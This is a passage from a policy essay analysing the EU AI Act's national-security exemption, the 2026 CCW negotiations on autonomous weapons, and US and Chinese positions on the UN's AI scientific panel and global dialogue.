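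According to Recital 24, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, the Act applies when someone uses a military or intelligence system for civilian, humanitarian or police work, even temporarily, and that user must make sure the system complies. A supplier that markets a system for both security and civilian purposes must comply from the start. An intelligence service may use a civilian product for national security without the Act applying to that use.

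The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, issued in February 2025, confirm that the exemption depends on what a system is used for, not who uses it. A private firm working for an intelligence service can be exempt, but police investigating crime cannot. The EU's own security agencies, such as Europol and the border agency Frontex, always fall under the Act. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

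### A face recognition system lent to the police

An intelligence service might buy a live face recognition system to look for foreign agents near government buildings, and later lend it to the police. The AI Act bans the police from using it in public places except to find certain victims, prevent a terrorist attack or a specific threat to life, or locate suspects in listed serious crimes. National law must also permit the use, and a court or independent authority must approve it, normally in advance.

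| Who uses the system, and why | Does the Act cover this use? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The intelligence service looks for foreign agents | No | Only other laws limit it |
| The police borrow it for a weekend to catch pickpockets | Yes | The Act bans this |
| The police borrow it to find a murder suspect | Yes | Lawful if national law permits it and a court or authority approves |
| The intelligence service takes it back | No | Only other laws limit it |

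Police who want to borrow an AI system built only for intelligence agencies would have to check it first. This could be difficult because the EU AI Act does not require the supplier to test or document such a system. The lack of testing and documentation will matter more from December 2027, when the Act's postponed rules for high-risk systems start to apply.

The case is harder if the intelligence service keeps the system, points it at a railway station and calls the police when the system recognises a wanted man. If he is wanted for murder, the service is helping with ordinary police work, and the Act should apply. If he is suspected of planning a bombing, the work could be described as either national security or policing, because terrorism threatens national security and is also one of the Act's exceptions for the police. The government can then choose the description that brings fewer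 rules. Outsiders may never find out, since exempt systems don't have to appear in the EU's register.

### How governments won the exemption

The Commission's April 2021 proposal excluded only military systems. National governments added national security to the exclusion during the negotiations. *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025) draws on more than 100 documents from closed meetings of the member states' ambassadors. The minutes for 18 November 2022 record the French representative saying that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". At a later meeting, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Finland, Hungary, Italy, Lithuania, Romania and Sweden backed France. A source in the European Parliament said that the battle was "one of the toughest" and that they had lost it.

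France also wanted more freedom for the police, a separate matter from Article 2(3). In a document of 24 November 2023, it asked to keep the option of searching for people by signs of their religion or politics, such as a badge, when they were involved in violent extremism or posed a terrorist risk. France's security claim here was fairly specific, since it identified a danger and limited the power to people connected with it. Nine days earlier, the French delegation had warned that companies might move to regions where fundamental rights "did not play a role", an economic argument that has little to do with protecting France from attack.

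The minutes are good evidence of what governments wanted, but the journalists' account of the consequences is less reliable. The journalists wrote that police could now freely use AI surveillance on demonstrations if they had national security concerns. Two weeks later, the Commission took a stricter view in its guidelines, which said that police work to protect public security falls within the Act. The guidelines would still not stop a government from insisting that a particular protest threatened the state itself.

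Lawyers and academics interviewed by Maggiore and colleagues disagree about how much the exemption matters. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer, expects little practical effect because national constitutions and other laws still protect people. Rosamunde van Brakel of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel answers that such protection usually comes after the harm, and that the people affected often can't complain. Her point is especially strong for secret surveillance, because people can't challenge a system they don't know about.

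### The governments' case

Governments based the exemption on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, under which national security "remains the sole responsibility" of each member state. This sovereignty objection is better than most because the member states wrote it into the treaty that gives the EU its powers. Recital 24 of the AI Act adds that public international law is a more suitable framework for military AI, and cites the "specific nature and operational needs" of national security work.

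The recital does not explain those needs, but they may include keeping regulators' files from hostile intelligence services. A file on a face recognition system, for example, might reveal whom the system can recognise and how to avoid it. The Act already addresses a similar worry about the police by having them register sensitive systems in a non-public part of the EU database. Governments could have asked for the same secrecy for their intelligence services, with inspection by cleared national officials, and left the Act's bans in place. An exemption from the whole Act is therefore wider than the security danger requires. Governments can defend it on grounds of sovereignty without showing such a danger, but they then have to show that the treaty gives them as much freedom as they claim.

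### Privacy International and La Quadrature du Net

On 6 October 2020, the EU Court of Justice considered whether EU law applies to measures taken for national security, in two judgments about communications data, meaning records of who contacted whom, when and from where. Privacy International, a British campaign group, had challenged rules that made companies pass such data in bulk to British intelligence agencies. La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, had challenged rules that made companies store everyone's data in case the authorities needed it. Several governments argued that the EU's directive on electronic privacy did not apply because the rules served national security, which the treaty reserved to them.

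According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Press Release No 123/20* (2020), national laws that require companies to store or hand over data fall within the ePrivacy Directive even when their purpose is national security. A government may define its own security interests, but invoking them does not by itself exempt a measure from EU law.

The Court ruled out transferring everyone's data to intelligence agencies. It allowed a government to order general storage of data only when facing a serious threat that is "genuine and present or foreseeable", for no longer than strictly necessary, and subject to binding review by a court or independent body. A government may have software analyse all users' data under the same conditions. It may track people live only if it has good reason to suspect them of involvement in terrorism, and it normally needs approval beforehand.

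These conditions are less strict than they sound when a threat seems permanent. In April 2021 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, accepted that the country faced such a threat and let general storage continue with regular reassessment. The French government then issued one-year storage orders and renewed them. In *National Security and Retention of Telecommunications Data*, Rojszczak calls the French court's position a distortion. Still, the government now has to state its reasons every year, and opponents can challenge them.

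### How far the judgments reach the AI Act

The 2020 judgments do not automatically apply to Article 2(3). The electronic privacy directive also excluded state security, but the Court limited that exclusion to what state agencies do themselves, without involving private companies. To get around the ruling, governments proposed in 2021 that a new electronic privacy law include a security exemption covering both public and private bodies. That law was never adopted, but Vogiatzoglou found almost the same wording in the AI Act. The Act's exemption applies "regardless of the type of entity", which appears to rule out the limit the Court imposed in 2020.

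Vogiatzoglou argues that the exemption may conflict with the Court's case law, which she ranks above ordinary legislation. This is uncertain because in 2020 the Court stopped governments from escaping a law that already covered them, whereas the EU's own legislators set the AI Act's scope and are generally free to regulate less than they could. The requirement of a genuine threat is also hard to apply to the AI Act. The Court imposed it on governments that wanted to restrict privacy rights, but the exemption in Article 2(3) depends only on an AI system's purpose, so an intelligence service can rely on it without showing that any threat exists.

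The Court's definition of national security is more likely to carry over, and the Commission's guidelines already use it. It covers activities that could seriously destabilise a country's basic structures, such as terrorism, but not road safety or the running of the courts. This partly answers the complaint in EUobserver's *The AI Act should not contain exemptions for 'national security'* that the term has no agreed definition. The line between national security and public security is still unclear. The Court distinguishes threats to national security from the general risk of disorder or crime by their seriousness and particular circumstances, but a company designing a system can hardly know which kind of threat its customer will face.

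EU data protection law also limits the exemption, because the AI Act leaves that law in force. If a shopping centre gives camera footage to an intelligence service, it must obey EU data protection law, and the EU Court of Justice can review a national law that compels it to share the footage. European Law Blog's *Bulk data interception/retention judgments of the CJEU* (2020) concludes that the treaty's exclusion covers only intelligence agencies' own activities. An agency that films people with its own cameras and analyses the footage with its own software could therefore fall outside both EU data protection law and the AI Act. It would still have to obey national law and the European Convention on Human Rights.

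Vogiatzoglou doubts that many systems will stay entirely within an intelligence service. Agencies depend on industry, and suppliers may not find it profitable to build a product only for security customers. A supplier that also wants to sell to the police has to comply with the Act. But the trade in spyware such as Pegasus, whose maker sells only to governments, suggests that some firms can profit from a few state customers.

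A dispute over the exemption might arise in Hungary, which in 2025 outlawed participation in Pride events and allowed the police to identify participants by face recognition. Civil liberties groups asked the Commission to take legal action. Tech Policy Press' *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* notes that Hungary had not invoked the security exemption but warns that it easily could. The claim would be weak under the Court's definition, since a peaceful march does not threaten to destabilise a state and the police would be enforcing an ordinary ban. However, someone would still have to bring the case, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports that a year after the Act's bans took effect in February 2025, no authority had announced any action to enforce them.

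## The talks on autonomous weapons

The EU's AI Act leaves military AI to public international law. Since 2013, governments have been discussing whether that law needs new rules for autonomous weapon systems, mostly in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The 1980 convention is meant to restrict weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or have indiscriminate effects. Its limits on particular weapons are in five protocols, which states join separately. Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, notes that a protocol on autonomous weapons would be the sixth. He writes for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, and his accounts of the talks are the most detailed available.

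The CCW has 128 parties and no inspectors. The parties decide everything by consensus, even a meeting's agenda, but this hasn't always prevented agreement. In 1995 they banned lasers designed to blind people, before armies had deployed them widely. But they adopted their most recent protocol, on unexploded shells and other remnants of war, in 2003. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) quotes Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, who argues that consensus in the CCW has gradually turned from "an aspiration to a requirement". States therefore gain far more influence by withholding their agreement than by giving it.

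### From discussion to a draft text

In 2013 the parties agreed only to hold talks. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, after which the parties set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) open to all of them. In 2021 they told the group to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (UN, 2022). Two years later they asked for something closer to a treaty text, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (UN, 2025). An "instrument" can be a treaty or a set of voluntary guidelines.

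The Netherlands, which chaired the group, said that the group's first three-year mandate would let it concentrate its efforts. The chair produced a draft and revised it from session to session. The December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), included a working definition of autonomous weapons, but with a warning that nothing was agreed until everything was agreed.

At the group's September 2025 session, Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) shows that the number of supporting countries had grown to more than 70 a year later. The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript. Løvold calls the report heavily watered down and says that American and Russian representatives deleted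 or weakened widely supported provisions.

### What governments want

Russia holds that international humanitarian law, which governs how armies fight, already covers autonomous weapons. That law requires armies to distinguish soldiers from civilians and forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military gain. Russia has also argued for years that each state should choose its own methods of human control over these weapons. In a 2024 working paper, as summarised by Jurist, Russia said that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests and keep to consensus.

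The United States agrees that existing law applies and prefers voluntary guidelines to new treaty rules. American officials have argued that autonomy can make strikes more accurate and so spare civilians, and that a ban might prevent improvements nobody can yet foresee. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve every attack. That year, the United States and several allies proposed draft articles setting out what they thought existing law forbids, such as weapons designed to attack civilians.

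Israel makes a similar case and relies on automated defences against rockets and missiles. India has called a binding treaty premature. It worries that new rules could widen the technological gap between states and discredit technology with civilian uses. In 2023 it voted against the UN General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons. It wants the discussion to stay in the CCW, where it can block decisions, as can every other party.

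Since 2018, China has supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defines them very narrowly. Under its definition, such a weapon has no human involvement at any stage, cannot be stopped once it starts, kills indiscriminately and learns in ways that exceed human expectations. Hardly any army would want a weapon it could not stop, so a ban on those terms would leave almost every weapon now under development, including China's, unaffected.

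Several European governments have sought a position between these and a broad ban. In 2022, France, Germany and five other states proposed that states forgo autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law and regulate the rest by limiting their targets, duration and area of use. European positions have since moved further apart. Austria, Belgium and Ireland are now among the leading advocates of a treaty, and in October 2026 Norway called for a strong mandate covering prohibitions and regulations.

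The International Committee of the Red Cross, the guardian of the Geneva Conventions, wants a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects their users cannot adequately predict. The treaty would allow other autonomous weapons within limits. In NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), the committee's legal adviser Georgia Hinds calls letting an algorithm decide who dies "a moral red line". Better technology might answer the worry about accuracy, but it would not remove this moral objection. Hinds adds that a machine cannot be held accountable for breaking the law.

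The two sides therefore disagree about what the problem is, as well as about the wording of a treaty. If the problem is mistakes, the American argument about accuracy is a serious reply, and evidence from testing could help settle the matter, but such evidence is irrelevant if killing by algorithm is wrong in itself.

### The Seventh Review Conference

The experts' mandate ended in 2026, and the review conference in Geneva had to decide what came next. In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027, with a draft protocol due the same year. Their proposal listed no prohibitions, leaving negotiators to develop them from the experts' text. On 23 October, Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, offered a slower timetable of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028.

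The first obstacle was a procedural dispute over when and how observers could speak. On 12 and 13 November, two smaller CCW meetings, on mines and on explosive remnants of war, ended without adopting their agendas. Russia wanted observers such as the European Union to speak only in a single session at the end of the day, and only "in a non-politicised manner". It also wanted the session to stop if any party complained. The EU had often used its speaking time to condemn Russia's war against Ukraine. Ireland called the demand "a prospective veto" over what observers said, and the United States and others also objected.

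Russia then blocked the agenda of the main conference when it opened on 16 November, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Once substantive talks began, the United States proposed five years of discussion about non-binding guidelines, NPR reports. Most parties that spoke favoured a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen wanted one within a year.

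The negotiations continued behind closed doors into the early hours of Saturday 21 November. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text changed:

| Stage | What the experts would do | What treaty supporters had conceded |
|---|---|---|
| Schialer's proposal | Negotiate a draft protocol by 2028 | A year's delay |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly restating existing law | Most of the new rules |
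| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" | A promise of a protocol |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" | Any statement of its legal force |
| By 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | The words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" |

The experts now have 2027 and 2028 to write this instrument. They will also recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Adopting the instrument will require another consensus decision.

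The loss of "negotiate" may be a less serious defeat than treaty supporters think. In 2019 Russia itself sponsored a General Assembly resolution to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee set up by the resolution produced a treaty. Unlike the 2026 mandate, however, that resolution specified that the result would be a convention. The 2026 mandate still improves on the CCW's earlier ones, since the group must now write an instrument rather than possible measures or elements. Its main weakness is that the states opposed to binding rules can wait until 2028 and object again.

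### Who blocked what

Press accounts differ on who was responsible. Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026), published on 20 November during the talks, names only Russia in its headline. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) blames opposition from large arms producers such as the United States and Russia. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) says that campaigners saw obstruction "largely by Russia" but also accused the United States. Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) reproduces a Swissinfo report that singles out American opposition.

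Official accounts don't settle the question. The conference's final document gives the agreed mandate, but there is no record of votes because the decision was made by consensus. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called the mandate "a significant step forward", but it had an interest in presenting its conference as a success. The campaigners also had an interest in naming a culprit.

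The public events are well documented. Russia explained its demands about observers at recorded meetings, and both countries had voted against negotiations in New York three weeks earlier. Evidence about the last hours is weaker because the meeting was closed. Løvold says that Russia "reportedly" objected to both phrases that disappeared after 2:00, and that its head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations.

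On this account, American opposition helped remove the commitment to a binding protocol earlier in the week, and Russia then forced the last changes to the remaining text. It isn't clear whether the United States would have accepted the 2:00 version if Russia had, because under the consensus rule it didn't have to state its position once Russia objected.

### What the numbers measure

On 29 October 2026, the General Assembly's First Committee voted by 163 to five, with nine abstentions, to call on the CCW to "advance to negotiations". Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, names the five as Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States. Neither China nor India voted against. Campaigners use several other figures for the size of the majority, which count different things:

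| Count | Who was counted | What they supported |
|---|---|---|
| 163 | UN members that voted yes | Negotiations in the CCW on "an instrument" |
| 130 | Countries whose statements researchers track | A new treaty, in some form |
| 98 | States the campaign counted midway through the review conference | A binding instrument, or openness to negotiating one |
| More than 70 | States that had said so by August 2026 | Negotiations based on the experts' text |

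The resolution used the same flexible word as the CCW's mandates, so a government that wants voluntary guidelines could vote for it. The 163 governments that voted yes were therefore not all voting for a treaty. The resolution also does not legally bind the CCW's parties.

The count of 98 states comes from the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots. Its headline, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, is firmer than Jurist's description of the same states as "supporting or open to negotiating" one. A government open to negotiating a treaty may still reject the result, so 98 is better read as an upper limit on firm support at the conference than as the number of likely signatories.

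The figure of more than 70 states is the most useful for predicting how the CCW's parties would vote under a different rule, because it concerns a particular text. Stop Killer Robots (2026) says 66 of those states belong to the convention. That is 52% of the 128 parties, enough for a simple majority but 20 short of two-thirds. Even a majority could not have passed the seven-state proposal in November, because a single objection was enough to block it.

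### The military AI summits

Governments have also tried to agree on voluntary principles outside the UN. The Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on responsible military AI in The Hague in February 2023, where the United States and China both endorsed a general call to action. At the second summit, in Seoul in 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed a more detailed text. China declined but said it remained open to working with others.

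The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed its non-binding text, and neither the United States nor China was among them. Delegates linked the reluctance partly to strained relations between the United States and its European allies. The text set out 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI weapons, clear chains of command and thorough testing. Its request that governments share information about how they oversee military AI applied only where sharing was consistent with their national security.

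The text set no legal limits, provided for no inspections and already exempted secrets, so it is hard to see how it could have deprived any government of a capability. A government might still refuse it for fear that voluntary principles would later become law, or to make a point about who writes the rules. The first reason is a security claim about a future treaty, and the second is a sovereignty objection.

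The American refusal also weakens the case for voluntary norms instead of a treaty. In Geneva that November, the United States asked for five years to discuss guidelines, nine months after declining to endorse a set of them. Other governments therefore have some reason to ask which guidelines it would accept. The United States may have objected to particular principles or to the forum, and it could consistently prefer guidelines it had helped to write.

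### Which security claims name a lost capability

Automated missile defence is the clearest example of a capability that a badly written treaty could take away. Suppose a ship's radar first detects four missiles 20 kilometres away, each flying at 700 metres a second, so that they arrive in about 29 seconds. If an officer needs ten seconds to approve each shot, the crew can fire at only two of them. A treaty that required human approval for each shot would therefore make the ship much easier to sink.

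An exemption for missile defenses would solve this problem. The Red Cross proposal already leaves room for them, since they target objects and operate for short periods, usually in places with few civilians.

In Ukraine, both sides jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, so a drone that can finish an attack on its own is far more useful than one that can't. A treaty requiring a person to approve the final strike would remove that advantage. A more permissive rule might let an operator send a drone to attack tanks within a set area for 20 minutes, even if the link then failed. This would preserve much of the military value, but without the link, nobody could stop a drone that mistook a tractor for a tank.

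Accounts differ on how far armies have already gone in using autonomous weapons. NPR reports that people still control, remotely, the drones killing civilians in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza. Activists cited by ABC News say that drones able to strike on their own have been used in a few cases, and Løvold refers to reports of civilian deaths from autonomous weapons in Ukraine. Some of the disagreement may be about where to draw the line between a weapon that follows a target its pilot chose and one that selects its own.

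The objections that prevailed in November were much broader than either example. Russia's call to balance humanitarian concerns against defence interests would apply to any rule on any weapon, and Russia tied it to no particular capability that negotiators could exempt. Russia's view that states should choose their own forms of human control is a sovereignty objection. Its quarrel with the EU was about who could criticise Russia at the talks.

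The argument that existing law is enough is also a poor basis for a security claim. If humanitarian law already forbids everything a treaty would, the treaty takes no lawful weapon away from anyone. A government that expects to lose a capability must think the treaty would go further than current law, and it should be able to say where. The United States came closer to doing this in 2023, when it and its allies listed what they considered already illegal. Other governments could compare that list with the experts' draft and argue about the difference.

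A better argument for the American position is that a binding definition may become outdated. Software changes quickly, and rules written for today's drones might restrict a harmless system or miss a dangerous one. Nonbinding guidelines are easier to revise. But the CCW lets its parties amend protocols, and a party can leave on a year's notice unless it is at war when the year ends. Those terms reduce the risk of being bound by a bad rule, though the consensus requirement makes amendments slow.

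India's worry about a technological gap resembles the Soviet objection to the Baruch Plan. A treaty that restricted weapons India has not yet built, while leaving richer states with the knowledge they gained from building them, could make India's disadvantage permanent. Because this concern is about what each state gives up, negotiators could address it by agreeing to share defensive technology or set a common starting date. It is less convincing as a reason not to begin negotiations, because India could press for such terms there.

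The most serious security claim is that a country that kept its promise could face an enemy that had secretly broken it. Two drones may be physically identical even if only one waits for a person's approval, and a software update can remove that requirement. An exemption for missile defence would not solve this problem. Inspectors would need access to the software, which Vaynman and Volpe expect states to refuse.

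This claim is sound against a ban on autonomous weapons that would win battles, but weak against a ban on weapons that are unpredictable or impossible to stop, because commanders have their own reasons to avoid those. States would gain little by cheating, so a narrow protocol banning such weapons could survive without inspections. It would fall well short of what the Red Cross wants, since it would still permit predictable weapons that target people.

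### Leaving the convention, as with landmines

Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty must now pursue one elsewhere. A week earlier, Grete Herlofson, head of the Norwegian Red Cross, had urged Norway to prepare a "parallel process" modelled on the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions.

The landmine process began in October 1996, when Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised delegates at a conference in Ottawa by inviting them back in December 1997 to sign a treaty that had not yet been written. Austria wrote the first draft. At the final negotiations in Oslo, the rules allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority, so no state had a veto. The United States asked for an exception for Korea and a nine-year delay before some obligations applied. Under consensus rules it could have blocked the treaty unless it got both, but in Oslo the other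 states could refuse. They did, and the United States did not sign.

The treaty changed behaviour well beyond its members. Legal trade in anti-personnel mines almost stopped, and members destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines. The United States stayed outside the treaty but used almost no mines for many years, though in 2024 it agreed to supply some to Ukraine. Recorded casualties fell by more than half between 1999 and 2013, partly because mines were cleared and some wars ended. The recent withdrawals show that the treaty has the least effect on countries that feel most threatened.

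A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably have less influence on states that stayed out than the landmine ban has had. By the 1990s mines were an old technology that rich armies could mostly replace, whereas autonomy is new, and several of the countries most likely to refuse a treaty are among those developing it fastest. Mines also left thousands of visibly injured people in countries at peace, which made it embarrassing for governments to defend using mines. Someone killed by an autonomous drone may look no different from someone killed by an ordinary one, and investigators may never learn which kind was used.

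But autonomous weapons could spread beyond the great powers. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, told NPR that some are easy to buy or even build, including for criminal groups. A treaty among a hundred countries could ban transfers and require members to control parts and software made on their territory. It would do little about exports from states that refused to join, and members with a hostile neighbour would still have the fear that led five countries to leave the mine ban. Norway, however, wants a strong treaty even though it borders Russia.

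The General Assembly offers another way around a veto. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty regulating the arms trade. Supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it days later by 154 votes to three, with 23 abstentions. Large exporters had taken part in negotiating the text, and the United States voted for it but never ratified it. China joined in 2020. A CCW text on autonomous weapons could follow the same path in 2028, and the October vote suggests that a moderate text would have enough support to pass.

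Supporters of a treaty don't have to choose permanently between the two forums. The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel have stayed out of the mine ban but joined the CCW's weaker 1996 protocol on mines. A mild protocol on autonomous weapons might likewise bind states that would not join a stronger treaty. If the experts have produced nothing by the end of 2028, a separate treaty would still be possible, but negotiations would start two years later, with more of the weapons already in use.

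## The United States, China and the UN's AI bodies

In the Geneva weapons talks, a government can describe a capability that a rule might take away. The two bodies that the UN General Assembly has set up for civilian AI impose no rules, but the United States objects to them too, while China supports them. The two countries nevertheless agreed in September 2026 to warn each other directly about AI incidents.

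### The panel and the dialogue

The Assembly created both bodies on 26 August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve three-year terms as individuals rather than as government delegates. Each year they are to publish a report summarizing existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where governments, companies and researchers discuss that report and compare policies.

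The founding resolution restricts both bodies to non-military AI and requires the panel's reports to be "non-prescriptive". The panel's experts may estimate what a rule would achieve, but they may not tell governments to adopt it. They also can't demand a company's data or enter its buildings. The dialogue's co-chairs write a non-binding summary of each meeting. The first meeting took place in Geneva in July 2026, alongside the UN's AI for Good summit, with El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. The next is due to take place in New York in 2027.

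The United States and China used to be closer on AI at the UN. In March 2024 the United States sponsored the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI, and China was among more than 120 co-sponsors. That July the United States supported a Chinese-sponsored resolution on helping poorer countries use AI.

The August 2025 resolution on the AI bodies also passed without a vote, even though American diplomats were willing to oppose a text alone. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, the American representative demanded a vote that morning on an unrelated text, about cooperation with a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against it.

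### The vote of February 2026

On 12 February 2026 the Assembly had to appoint the 40 experts, whom the Secretary-General had recommended as a single list. This time the United States asked for a vote. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to two. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote, so the list had the support of 97% of those taking part but only 61% of all members.

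According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the American representative objected "with sovereignty in mind" and called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition this century.

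Her advice to concentrate on peace and security is hard to reconcile with the rest of American policy. The panel is not allowed to study military AI, the part of the subject closest to peace and security. When other UN members took up the issue in the First Committee, American officials rejected global control there too.

Ukraine abstained because it objected to one of the proposed experts, not on grounds of sovereignty. Its representative supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about Russia's nominee, who he said had close links to Russian institutions and helped to manage a leading state-owned bank. Members voted on the whole list, so Ukraine could not vote against one name. The summary gives no reasons for Paraguay's vote or Tunisia's abstention, so the United States was the only country on record as opposing the panel itself.

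### The American case

Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. He explained why more fully in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026), saying that governance should serve the needs of particular people and "so it must be local". He called international efforts "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination".

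Kratsios did not address the possibility that an international body could be useful without issuing binding rules. A government can read the panel's reports without giving up any self-determination, just as it can read a foreign weather forecast. If the panel is purely symbolic, as Kratsios suggested, it wastes time but does not threaten any country's independence.

Most of his speech was about economics. He compared AI with nuclear power, which he thinks the world neglected for decades out of fear. He argued that policies built around speculative risks protect established companies and shut developing countries out of the AI economy. He is right that compliance costs fall hardest on small firms. But this is an argument against bad regulation, which national governments can also write, and the panel doesn't regulate. He also complained that the UN dialogue maintained "a general atmosphere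 of fear", though its first annual meeting was still five months away.

Kratsios also promoted American technology. He defined "real AI sovereignty" as "owning and using best-in-class technology", and he announced loans, standards work and volunteers to help other countries adopt American systems. Here he was using "sovereignty" in its other sense, a country's capacity to run its own AI. Using one word for both senses made rejecting UN governance and buying American technology sound like a single decision. "They build it; it's yours," he said of the infrastructure American companies would supply. Four months later, Washington's order against Anthropic cut off every foreign user of Fable 5, and customers found that owning a data centre is of little help if someone else controls the model.

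The speech contains almost no security argument, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in AI talks with China, has made one elsewhere. In June he said that America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he went further and warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). President Trump said that month that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

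This is a real security claim, since a rival with much better AI might well gain a military advantage. It applies to rules that slow the United States more than China. A limit that slowed both equally could leave the American lead intact, depending on whether China complied. None of this applies to a report that neither country has to act on.

### What an advisory panel could endanger

The most obvious danger of any international body is that it could expose secrets. With the panel, this risk is about as low as it can be for such a body, because its experts review existing research and have no right of access to anything else. Experts from Russia or China learn nothing through their membership that a government has not chosen to release.

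A more plausible worry is that the panel's findings will lead to rules later. The precedent is climate policy, which Kratsios named as one of the "ideological, risk-focused obsessions" that become excuses for central management. Governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 1988, and it published its first assessment in 1990. A UN climate treaty followed by 1992, and the Kyoto Protocol set binding limits on rich countries' emissions in 1997. A scientific panel can therefore help create demand for binding rules within a decade. But the climate panel's reports did not oblige the United States to ratify Kyoto, and it never did.

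Governments approve the main summaries of the climate panel's reports line by line, but the AI panel's experts do not need anyone's approval for their wording, which might bother a sceptical government. Britain, which supported the AI panel, raised a milder version of this concern after the February vote, asking the experts to agree and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements. If biased findings were its main concern, the United States could have asked for the same thing or for a role in reviewing drafts.

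The panel could also hurt American companies. A regulator in Brazil or South Korea might cite the panel's report when tightening the law, and an American developer would then have to comply or lose that market. This harm is realistic, but it is commercial, and it would come from another government exercising its own sovereignty, which Kratsios says he wants governments to do.

The American objection to the panel therefore fails as a security claim. The United States can't point to a secret or a capability that the panel would put at risk. The remaining danger is that science will build support for later rules, but the United States can decline those rules when they are proposed. Sovereignty still entitles it to stay away from the panel, but that gives other governments little reason to do the same, and in February only Paraguay voted with the United States.

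### Paris and New Delhi

The declarations from a separate series of AI summits are also voluntary. At the Paris summit in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China and India, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance said there that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also warned governments against AI partnerships with authoritarian regimes, which he said would try to take control of their partners' information infrastructure.

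A government spokesperson said Britain had not signed because the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Britain was complaining that the text did too little about security, not that signing it would make the country less safe. A government with that complaint would normally propose stronger wording, or sign and pursue the missing subject elsewhere. Critics suspected that Britain simply did not want to be seen disagreeing with Washington, which the government denied. The government's other actions give its explanation some support, since within days it had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and focused it more on crime and weapons.

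The United States did endorse the declaration from the next summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, along with China, Britain and more than 80 others. The non-binding text affirmed respect for national sovereignty and focused on spreading AI's benefits. During the summit, India joined Pax Silica, the American initiative on secure supply chains.

| Text or body | What it requires | United States | China |
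|---|---|---|---|
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Nothing binding | Refused | Signed |
| Creation of the UN bodies, August 2025 | Nothing binding | Did not ask for a vote | Supported |
| Appointment of the panel, February 2026 | Nothing binding | Voted against | Supported |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Nothing binding | Endorsed | Endorsed |
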